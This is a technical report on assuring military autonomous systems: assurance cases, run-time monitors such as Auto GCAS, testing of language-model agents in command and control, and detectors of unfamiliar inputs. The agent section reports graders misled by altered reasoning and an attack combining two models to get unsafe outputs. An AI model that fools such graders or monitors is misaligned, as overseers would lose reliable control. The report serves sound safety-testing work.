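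Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York have published two methods for building such cases. *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, or AMLAS (2021), covers the learned component in six stages: the scope of the case, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a standard argument pattern, which developers complete with their own evidence. For the drone, a requirement to mislabel fewer than 1% of vehicles would lead to a data requirement, such as images of every vehicle type from every likely angle.

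The companion method, SACE (2022), covers the whole system and its surroundings. One of its stages requires developers to explain how the system will remain safe outside its intended context, which makes run-time competence part of the approval. The approving authority must still decide what error rate is acceptable, because neither method sets one.

### From assumptions to monitors

Once the drone is in service, people or software can check each assumption in its assurance case. The table shows how this might work.

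| Assumption in the drone's case (invented) | What to monitor | Effect on the case if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is high | Clock and position | The 1% limit no longer applies |
| The ground is dry | Camera images, recent rain | The trials support a limit of only 5% |
| Vehicles look like those in the trials | A detector of unfamiliar images, reports of new camouflage | No known limit on errors |
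| The software is the version tested | Version number before take-off | The trials need repeating |
| Patrols look before acting | Records of how often they check or reject labels | Wrong labels do more harm than the case allows |

The case as a whole may be unreliable even when each assumption is fairly safe. If each of the five assumptions holds on 95% of flights, and they fail independently, all five hold on only 77% of flights (0.95⁵). A reader given only the 1% limit would not know this.

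### Updating confidence during operation

Topcu and colleagues thought an assurance argument should ideally adapt continually as its context changes, in a way that everyone concerned can see. A dynamic assurance case does this by linking the argument to live data, so that confidence in its claims rises or falls during operation.

Suppose the forecast gives a 95% chance that the ground under the drone is dry. A sensor for wet ground raises an alarm over 80% of wet ground and, by mistake, over 10% of dry ground. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the ground is dry becomes:

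0.95 × 0.10 / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 70%

A second, independent alarm would reduce the figure to 23%. An alarm from the next frame of the same camera would reduce it very little, because the two frames are not independent. The commander also has to decide in advance how low the figure may fall before the patrol stops relying on the drone.

The calculation looks more precise than it is, because the 80% and the 10% are themselves test results. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed proposed techniques for calculating confidence in assurance arguments, showed that the techniques could produce implausible results, and found little evidence that any would be trustworthy in practice. Nobody should take "70%" literally, but a change in the figure may still be a useful warning.

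### A test case: aircraft that taxi by camera

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded work on these methods in its Assured Autonomy programme. One of the systems studied was an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network and camera images to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Its task is easier to specify than the drone's because an engineer can define "stay near the centreline" exactly in terms of the aircraft's position.

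Fremont and colleagues (2020) ran the system in a flight simulator while their software varied the conditions in search of failures. In some conditions, the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. After they traced the causes and retrained the network, several kinds of failure disappeared and the aircraft followed the centreline better overall. However, the search could not show that no failures remained, and it was done only in simulation.

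Asaadi, Denney and colleagues (2020) used the taxiing problem to develop a dynamic assurance case. Their software estimated during operation how likely the system was to keep its required properties, which could guide decisions about reducing risk. The relevant property is simple to measure in taxiing because surveyors know where the centreline is. The drone has no such reference during a mission, because it gets no feedback on whether its last label was right.

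Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) studied a controller that uses images to steer a taxiing aircraft. They trained a second network to generate the view of the runway for a given position and heading, and joined it to the controller. They proved that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway for every image the second network could generate. In the version that Ladner and colleagues describe, the combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two that vary the surroundings. Real runways may have features that the second network never generates, which the proof would not cover. A similar proof for the drone would cover only the camouflage that its developers had thought to include.

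### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Leveson (2011) objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. The drone's developers would make this mistake if they left failed test runs out of their assurance case.

A British military accident supports her point. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the accident. Those responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

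Defenders of assurance cases reply that any approval process can suffer from this bias, and that a written argument at least lets a critic see which step to attack. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) goes further by making the search for defeaters part of the method, with a record of how the developers resolved each one. This is a good answer if the person looking for defeaters is independent and has time to search thoroughly. A team under pressure to field the drone could list only the doubts it already knows how to answer. An independent reviewer asked to argue against fielding, with access to both the failed and the successful runs, would be a better safeguard than more paperwork for the developers.

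### Language-model agents in command and control

Command and control is how commanders direct forces to accomplish a mission. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence such testing could justify.

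The researchers considered language models with software that lets them use tools, remember earlier sessions and delegate tasks to other agents. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions on which the practices depend. One is that test results remain valid until somebody changes the system, but an agent with a memory may behave differently a week later even if its software hasn't changed. They concluded that documented methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system is acceptable, and proposed ten narrower claims that testers might support if the methods mature.

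The first item on the list is a bounded mission envelope, meaning that people trust the agent only for a particular role in a stated context. Developers of driverless cars similarly specify the range of weather, roads and speeds in which a car may operate, and then sample scenarios from that range. Military operations are harder to specify because the enemy tries to change the conditions.

Staying within a role is not enough either. Suppose an agent proposes moving two units. One move sends a maintenance unit to another support area. The other removes the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treated both as "reassign a unit" and tried only one could easily miss the dangerous proposal.

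Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to examine each step, so that they can recognise an unsafe plan even when the agent's final answer looks acceptable. Language models can help with the grading, but they are easy to mislead. In one experiment, altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues also want software to check high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent carries them out. Engineers could formally verify a policy before deployment, such as a rule that certain actions need prior authorisation, and the software would compare each proposed action with it at run time. Monitors in other autonomous systems override unsafe commands in a similar way.

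Three of the claims concern changes in an agent's behaviour. Before fielding, testers would run the same task many times from the same starting memory to measure how much the results normally vary. In service, a monitor would detect changes larger than that. People would then need logs and replays to find the cause and to judge whether the agent had sensibly changed its priorities or drifted from its orders. They must also be able to correct the behaviour in time. If a commander cancels an order, the correction must reach every agent that has stored the order or made plans from it.

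The last four claims concern teams of agents. Testers would need to show that:

- the assembled team performs as the tests of its members suggest, with any difference measured and explained;
- people can observe and test the messages between agents;
- investigators can trace a failure to its origin;
- monitors detect new abilities or goals that arise only in the team.

In an experiment the researchers cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it is a good reason to attack the whole team in tests. Testers could also plant faults and alter messages to see how errors spread. In service, the assurance case would have to be reviewed again when a new agent joined, and the decision to field the system would have to be renewed as the evidence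 behind it went out of date.

The researchers inferred these problems from published documents, without testing a fielded system, and many of the methods they discuss have never been tried in command and control. They could not say how large a change in behaviour should trigger new tests, or how much of a commander's judgement can be turned into rules that software can check. The largest gap is in supervision, because none of the ten claims covers whether an operator understands the agents well enough, and has enough time, to stop them. Until someone can measure that, a promise of human oversight shows only that an operator will be present.

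## Run-time monitors that override unsafe actions

Run-time assurance pairs a complex controller with a simpler one that can overrule it. When engineers cannot verify a neural network in every condition, they verify the simpler controller, which then checks the network's commands throughout each flight. This can keep a vehicle within limits such as a minimum height or distance, provided that the limit can be defined and the vehicle can measure how close it is to reaching it.

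### How the parts work together

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the general architecture. A typical design repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes a command. It may be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot.
2. A monitor predicts whether the vehicle could still reach safety after carrying out that command.
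3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, a switch sends a command from a backup controller instead, such as "brake" or "climb".
5. The switch returns control to the primary controller once the danger has passed.

The monitor has to look ahead because a vehicle can be within its limits when a crash is already certain. If a car is heading for a wall at 100 miles an hour and is two feet away, it hasn't crashed yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore count a state as safe only if the vehicle can stay within its limits from then on, using the brakes or engines it has.

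A backup controller also needs somewhere safe to take the vehicle. A ground robot can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so its backup controller may fly it repeatedly around a circle that is clear of obstacles. In war, that circle should also be out of range of enemy fire, which is much harder to check than terrain.

Engineers can calculate the set of safe states in advance, or the vehicle can simulate a recovery from its present state during operation. Advance calculation becomes impractical for complicated vehicles. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but long recoveries are harder to predict accurately than short ones. If the software fails to find a new recovery path, the vehicle can follow the last one that passed a safety check. Even an unverified neural network can therefore propose recovery paths, as long as a verified program checks each one.

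None of this depends on how the primary controller works, so developers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. This reduces the testing needed after each update, but only for the properties the monitor protects. Hobbs and colleagues warned that developers still need some confidence in the primary controller. A drone whose monitor constantly overrides it may avoid collisions but never complete a mission.

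### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The switching design comes from Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In *The Simplex Architecture for Safe Online Control System Upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described how to replace control software while the equipment is running. The new version takes control, and a simple, well-understood controller takes over if the new one pushes the equipment towards an unsafe state. Sha made a more general case for this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

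In 2017, ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269, the first standard for using run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. The first version followed Simplex, and the 2021 revision allowed other kinds of safety filter. Hobbs and colleagues regarded this work as a near-term route to certifying controllers that engineers can't verify by existing standards. A developer still has to work out the right limits for a particular aircraft and show that the monitor enforces them.

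The standard includes designs with several backup controllers, which can conflict. Suppose an aircraft is about to hit a hill and also leave its permitted area. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so the aircraft may clear the hill by crossing the boundary. That would be acceptable at the edge of a test range but possibly not at a national border. A single controller that accounts for both limits can sometimes find a path that respects both, but it takes more time and money to build.

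### When a vehicle must brake

A simple braking problem shows what a monitor has to calculate. A robot truck is moving at speed v towards an obstacle. Its brakes slow it at rate a, and they take effect τ seconds after the monitor detects the danger. The monitor must act when the distance to the obstacle is:

d = vτ + v² / (2a)

At 30 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the truck covers 15 m before the brakes take effect and another 90 m while stopping. The monitor must therefore act 105 m from the obstacle.

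That answer assumes the truck can decelerate at 5 m/s². If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the truck needs 165 m to stop, and if it starts braking at 105 m it hits the obstacle at about 19 m/s. A sensor error can also cause a collision. If the sensor reads 105 m when the true distance is 95 m, the truck hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, even on a dry road. In both cases the monitor calculates correctly, but from a wrong assumption or measurement. Engineers can allow for such errors by making the monitor act earlier, but it will then intervene unnecessarily more often.

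### The smallest safe change

A switch that does nothing until the last moment and then brakes fully is hard on equipment and passengers. It can also alternate rapidly between the two controllers near the limit, unless engineers make the backup keep control for a minimum time or until a set condition holds. A safety filter is gentler because it changes the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires.

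Engineers first define a function h(x) of the vehicle's state x, such as its position and speed. The function is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, so the vehicle is safe as long as:

h(x) ≥ 0

The filter then limits how fast the vehicle may approach the edge:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and not at all at the edge, so a vehicle that starts inside the safe set stays there. The filter chooses the command u that meets this condition and is closest to the desired command u_des, by minimising ‖u − u_des‖².

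For the truck, h can be the distance remaining when the brakes take effect, minus the distance needed to stop:

h = (d − 15) − v² / 10

The 15 m is the distance the truck covers during the delay at 30 m/s. If u is the truck's acceleration, h changes at a rate of −v − vu/5, which is −30 − 6u at 30 m/s. With α(h) = 0.5h, the filter allows the following commands.

| Distance to the obstacle at 30 m/s | h | What the filter allows |
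|---|---|---|
| 195 m | 90 m | Accelerating at up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 165 m | 60 m | Holding speed, but not accelerating |
| 135 m | 30 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 105 m | 0 m | Braking at 5 m/s² |

If the primary controller is already braking at 3 m/s² when the truck is 135 m away, the filter changes nothing. If the controller commands a constant speed at that distance, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s², the smallest change that meets the condition. Choosing α(h) = h would let the truck keep accelerating until it was 135 m away. In theory, the obstacle would be no less safe, but the truck would have to brake more sharply, with less room for error.

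The filter gives a mathematical guarantee only if a permitted command that meets the condition always exists, and only for the engineers' model of the vehicle. It also needs more computation than a switch.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a run-time assurance system whose primary controller is a human pilot. It entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in 2014. It prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually after losing consciousness, becoming disoriented or concentrating too hard on something else. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The company's page *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

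In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded, and his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he could not respond. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately. It compares this path with stored terrain heights plus a safety buffer. When the path touches the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

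The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine. A system with several manoeuvres interferes less because it can wait until only one of them would still work. But a single manoeuvre is easier to verify and matches what pilots learn in training.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Without the last rule, a navigation fault could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But the pilot has no protection whenever one of these exceptions applies.

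Pilots can choose between two levels of protection. The "norm" mode has buffers large enough for most flying. The "min" mode shrinks them so that pilots can fly close to the ground without setting off a recovery, but it provides less protection. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues reported that the off switch helped pilots come to trust the system.

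### Aircraft and pilots saved

The reported number of F-16s saved by the system has hardly changed for years. In 2020 Asia Times reported that it had saved nine aircraft and ten people. By April 2022 the total was 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced that Israel's F-16s would receive the system. She still put the figure at no fewer than 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, NEWSru.co.il reported in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Either the system saved no more F-16s in over four years, or the company had not updated its count.

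The Air Force Safety Center credits the software with three F-22 saves, in 2016, 2020 and 2021. Lockheed Martin counts only the 2020 event, in Alaska, as a definite save, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The combined total is therefore between 13 and 15 aircraft. Counts can differ because a save is a judgement about what would have happened without the system. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive is a clear case, but a disoriented pilot might have recovered in time.

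These counts leave out crashes of aircraft that carried the system, and recoveries that pilots did not need, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. In a US National Guard article, a NASA test director said that the system was 98% effective at eliminating crashes and that his team had based its tests on past fighter accidents. The figure is good evidence about accidents of those kinds, assuming the system is on and working. It doesn't measure how often pilots turn the system off, or how often a crash occurs during one of the exceptions.

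The saves are still much stronger evidence than most autonomous systems have. In the 2016 case, warnings and a human supervisor had both failed to stop the dive. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the US Navy was about to begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

Run-time assurance becomes more important when a neural network replaces the human pilot. DARPA and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried this in the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, under the Air Combat Evolution programme. Between December 2022 and September 2023 they made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Sha and colleagues designed Simplex for this kind of rapid change.

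In September 2023 a learned agent flew the X-62A in a practice dogfight against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The team required the agents to follow safety rules that human pilots use in practice combat. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent, but DARPA announced in April 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights. The tests showed that learned agents could fly close to another aircraft under supervision. They are weaker evidence of how safe the agents would be alone, because a count of pilot interventions leaves out any occasions when automatic limits corrected the agent first.

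A later project, Have Remy, trained agents to evade missiles. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes how developers selected the agents that performed best in computer simulations and then tried them in the X-62A over California. Pilots took off, used a tablet to hand control to the agent and stood by to take over. Because the missiles were simulated, the flights tested the agents' manoeuvres more thoroughly than their response to a real missile's unpredictable behaviour.

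### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The uncrewed jets that the Air Force is developing to accompany its fighters have no pilot on board to take the controls. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026) describes a flight in which one operator on the ground supervised a YFQ-42A for four hours while software from Collins Aerospace generated its piloting commands. The account comes from the company and does not include a count of interventions. The Air Force Safety Center listed the wider programme as entering weapons-integration testing in the same month, February 2026.

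A YFQ-42 crashed that April. The manufacturer's president traced the crash to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. An autopilot turns commands such as "climb" into movements of the control surfaces. If a monitor checks only the mission software above the autopilot and sends its recovery commands through that autopilot, an autopilot fault can go undetected and also block the recovery.

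Engineers can reduce this risk by putting monitors at several levels. Hobbs and colleagues described a design with separate checks on the aircraft's stability, its steering commands, its planned route and its assigned tasks. The lowest level needs a backup that does not use the faulty part.

### Letting operators set the limits

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-year Air Force Research Laboratory programme, known as STARS, in which a neural network steers one spacecraft around another to inspect it. A safety filter checks the network's commands against up to 14 constraints at once. For example, the spacecraft must not collide with its target, point sensitive instruments at the Sun, run short of power, or drift into a collision if its thrusters fail. A switch handles constraints that don't fit the filter's mathematics,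 such as the limit on total fuel use.

The prototype interface lets a human supervisor change the constraints during a mission. The supervisor can set a minimum distance, rank the constraints by priority or turn one off. A timeline shows when the filter intervened and which constraint caused it. The designers found it easier to give people control over the filter than over the network. They had hoped to let operators reweight the network's goals in real time, but the method was not ready, so operators instead choose among networks trained for different priorities, such as saving fuel.

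Adjustable constraints are useful because no engineer can foresee every mission, but they make the guarantee depend on the operator's choices. If someone lowers the minimum distance to 5 m when the spacecraft needs 50 m, the filter will enforce a limit that is too low. The approving authority could reduce this risk by fixing a range for each constraint and letting operators choose only within it.

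The networks and most versions of the filter took less than two milliseconds to run on two types of processor suitable for spacecraft, which is fast enough for ten commands a second. The researchers also tested the software on drones made to move like satellites. They left it to later studies to find out whether operators understand the interface and trust the system to the right degree.

In one study, neural network controllers trained with a safety filter came to depend on it in risky situations, unless the researchers penalised them each time it intervened. Such a controller can look safe when tested with its filter but behave badly if the filter fails. Testers should therefore record how often the filter intervenes as well as whether the vehicle stays safe.

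### False alarms and wide margins

A nuisance activation is an intervention that the situation did not require. To decide which automatic recoveries count as nuisances, the Auto GCAS developers had pilots fly towards the ground in 1995 at various speeds and angles and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could still avoid the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an automatic recovery that starts later is not a nuisance. An aircraft travelling at 400 knots covers about 300 m in 1.5 seconds.

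Even a low rate of false alarms can make most interventions unnecessary, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a pilot needs rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours and the system intervenes unnecessarily once in 10,000. Ten of every 11 interventions would then be unnecessary. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy* mentions a low-level F-35C flight over West Virginia in 2019 that checked for false warnings in the conditions most likely to produce them.

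The order of the designers' requirements therefore makes sense. If the danger is the same throughout, a system that would prevent 98% of crashes, but that pilots leave on for only 80% of their flying time, prevents about 78% of them, which is fewer than a system that prevents 90% and is always on.

Wide margins cause problems even when nobody turns the monitor off. If engineers set the truck's monitor for wet roads, it also intervenes at 165 m on dry roads, 60 m earlier than necessary. In combat, intervening too early may be fatal. A fighter that flies low behind hills to avoid radar becomes easier to detect when its monitor makes it climb, and the monitor accounts for the terrain but not for enemy missiles. Letting pilots choose smaller buffers is a reasonable solution for crewed aircraft, but an uncrewed aircraft needs a rule set in advance, and the best fallback may differ from one mission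 to another.

### What a monitor cannot measure

A monitor can protect only a property that someone has specified and that the vehicle can sense. To keep the invented reconnaissance drone from hitting a hill, the monitor needs the drone's position and speed, a terrain map and a model of how fast the drone can climb. An enemy who feeds the drone false satellite-positioning signals may make the monitor compare the drone's path with the wrong part of the map. Checks for missing or impossible readings help against ordinary faults, but a careful attacker can keep the false position plausible.

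The drone's wrong labels are harder to override, because a monitor would need the same exact definition of a tank that a proof would, and nobody knows how to write one. If the drone mislabels 9% of vehicles, as in the earlier calculation, a perfect terrain monitor would prevent every crash into a hill but leave that 9% unchanged.

Developers can still limit what happens after a mistake. A monitor could withhold labels in the last hour before sunset, when the drone was unreliable in tests. It could also stop another machine from acting on the label "tank" until a person confirms it. But if the drone labels a truck a tank at midday over dry ground, the first rule does not apply, and the second helps only if the person notices the error.

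## How well systems detect the limits of their own competence

A patrol can tell from a clock when the last hour before sunset begins, but it needs the drone's own software to warn it about a new kind of netting. When DARPA (2019) launched a research programme on this problem, it stated that autonomous systems could not give people real-time feedback when weather or lighting changed their competence. Several methods now produce such feedback. They work best when the change is large or affects many images, and worst when an enemy makes sure the drone sees something familiar.

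### Unfamiliar images, uncertain labels and failing missions

Software can look for three different warning signs: an unfamiliar input, an uncertain model and a task that is likely to fail.

An image is unfamiliar if it is unlike the images in the training and test sets, but the drone may still label it correctly. For instance, a truck parked on snow may have a clear outline even though the developers never photographed one there.

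A model is uncertain when it divides its probability among several labels, such as 55% for "truck" and 40% for "tank". This can happen even with familiar images, because a distant vehicle that covers only a few pixels is hard to identify even at midday over dry ground.

A task is likely to fail if the system probably won't achieve what its operator wants. A strong headwind could drain the drone's battery before it reaches the road, and its pictures wouldn't show this.

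The remedies differ too. If the image is unfamiliar, the developers need more data. If the label is uncertain, the drone may only need to fly closer. If the mission is likely to fail, the operator needs another plan.

A classifier's percentages are weak evidence of whether it is competent to classify a picture. Its last step usually converts raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 100%, whatever the picture shows. If such a classifier has only the labels "truck", "tank" and "car", it must divide 100% among them even when the picture shows a cow, and it may give one of them 97%.

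### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

Before a neural network chooses a label, it turns the image into a list of numbers, its features. One common detector measures how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

Here z is the feature list of the new image x, μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and Σ describes how the features normally vary, both individually and together. A departure from the average adds more to the distance if the feature normally varies little.

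Suppose the network has two unrelated features. For trucks, the first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An image with features (14, 4) is 2 standard deviations from the average truck. An image with features (12, 6) is closer in ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is about 4.1, because the second feature almost never reaches 6 for trucks.

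Developers can then set a threshold by measuring the distance for familiar images that they kept out of training, and flag any new image whose distance exceeds that of 95% of them. The false-alarm rate will be about 5%, provided that conditions stay the same. Developers cannot use this method to choose what share of unfamiliar images the detector catches, because they have no unfamiliar images to measure.

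A simpler detector flags an image when the classifier's highest probability is low. It needs no distances, but it would miss the cow.

### Results on overhead images and radar

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested detectors on overhead photographs of scenes such as coastlines. They trained three classifiers on one collection and tested them on images from two others, keeping only the kinds of scene that the collections shared. On the harder new collection, the smallest classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, and the best classifier's fell from 98.8% to 91.5%.

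Six detectors that judge one image at a time, tested with the smallest classifier, had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. AUROC is a standard measure of such detectors. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen outside case receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen inside case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Mahalanobis distance scored highest but took 3.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.25 milliseconds for the simple probability check.

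A second measure, FPR95, describes performance at one threshold. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, defines it as the share of outside cases that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of inside cases. Other researchers use the reverse, the share of inside cases that a detector flags when it catches 95% of outside cases. Almansour and Tonguz's detectors scored between 0.83 and 0.88, which is poor under either definition, because they would either miss more than four in five outside images or flag more than four in five inside ones.

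One reason may be that researchers developed many of these methods for a different problem. *COOkeD* (2025) describes the aim of out-of-distribution detection as finding new classes. A known class in changed lighting or style counts as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to handle it. By that definition, a detector should flag a type of tank absent from the drone's training data but accept a familiar truck at dusk, even if the drone is unreliable at dusk. Buyers therefore need to know which kind of change a detector's benchmark tested.

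Almansour and Tonguz's result also shows that a classifier can be right about unfamiliar images. The smallest classifier was still right on 84.4% of the new images, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would have rejected more than five correct answers for every wrong one.

Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEarthSensing*, built a benchmark that covers both kinds of change. It has 157,674 images in 189 categories, including satellite, drone and infrared images. For the main satellite collection, 94 categories are known to the classifier, 48 are new and easy to tell apart from the known ones, and 47 are new and hard to tell apart. They built it partly because recent methods scored so highly within older, smaller collections that researchers learned little from comparing them. Almansour and Tonguz used two of those older collections, and their detectors did poorly once the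 images came from a different collection.

Radar results can look much better. The *Von Mises* study removed receiver channels from a simulated automotive radar and added noise. Two methods for recognising the degraded signals had AUROCs of 0.974 to 0.991 and 0.941 to 0.959. These are good results for detecting a damaged sensor, but weak evidence that the methods would work on radar images of the ground, where the sensor may work perfectly while the enemy changes what it records.

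### How many alarms are false

Even a good detector produces many false alarms if the drone rarely leaves its envelope. If the detector flags a share h of outside cases and a share f of inside ones, the share of its alarms that are correct is:

P(out) × h / [P(out) × h + P(in) × f]

Suppose the drone's detector flags 90% of outside cases and 5% of inside ones, which is far better than the detectors above. The first two rows of the table apply it to 10,000 vehicles. The last two rows use figures close to Almansour and Tonguz's results, with one row for each definition of FPR95.

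| Detector and share of use outside the envelope | Correct alarms | False alarms | Outside cases missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% outside and 5% inside; 5% of use outside | 450 | 475 | 50 | 49% |
| Same detector; 1% of use outside | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| Flags 15% outside and 5% inside; 5% of use outside | 75 | 475 | 425 | 14% |
| Flags 95% outside and 85% inside; 5% of use outside | 475 | 8,075 | 25 | 6% |

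In the first row, about half the alarms are false, and the drone still labels 50 outside vehicles (0.5% of all uses) without a warning. For 90% of alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%, or to 0.1% if only 1% of uses were outside.

The detector is still useful. With the invented failure rates used earlier, 1% inside the envelope and 40% outside, the drone would mislabel 295 of the 10,000 vehicles without a detector. If the drone withholds every flagged label, about 110 errors remain. But it withholds about 740 correct labels to prevent 185 wrong ones, assuming that flagged vehicles are no harder to label than others in the same group. Whether losing four correct labels to avoid one error is worthwhile depends on what the patrol would do with the label.

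False alarms also accumulate over a mission. If each familiar vehicle has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm and the alarms are independent, a drone that passes 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). A rule that ends the mission at the first alarm would stop most such flights.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's percentages into a set of labels with a guaranteed error rate. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer gave the standard account in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). A common version works like this:

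1. The developers set aside n labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, they calculate the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score, q, is the calibration quantile.
4. For a new image, the system reports every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

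The guarantee is:

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.7, the drone reports every label with a probability of at least 30%. When it gives 55% to "truck", 40% to "tank" and 5% to "car", it reports "truck or tank". When it gives 98% to "truck", it reports only "truck". When it divides its probability almost equally among four labels, none reaches 30%, and the resulting empty set serves as a warning.

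The proof works by ranking the new image's score among the 99 calibration scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th-smallest calibration score. This holds even if the classifier's percentages are inaccurate. However, a poor classifier produces larger sets, and a patrol gains little from a drone that always reports "truck, tank or car".

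The guarantee is an average over all images. If 95% of images come from midday and 5% from dusk, the prediction set could contain the correct label 92% of the time at midday and only 52% at dusk, and the average would still be 90%. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration images, the true rate for a particular threshold could easily be 87% or 93%.

The crucial assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new one is equally likely. An army that calibrates the drone at midday and flies it at dusk breaks this assumption, as does an enemy who chooses what the drone sees. The system would keep reporting sets with a nominal 90% guarantee while the share of sets containing the correct label fell.

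Statisticians have adapted conformal prediction to changing conditions. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) reweighted the calibration data to match the new conditions. Their method requires an estimate of how the mix of inputs has changed, and it works only if the relationship between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same. Gibbs and Candès (2021) adjusted the threshold in response to errors, but this requires learning the correct answer after each prediction, which rarely happens during a mission.

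### Confidence in language models

A language model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration matters for military planning tools because a commander may see a recommendation and a confidence level but have no time to check the evidence.

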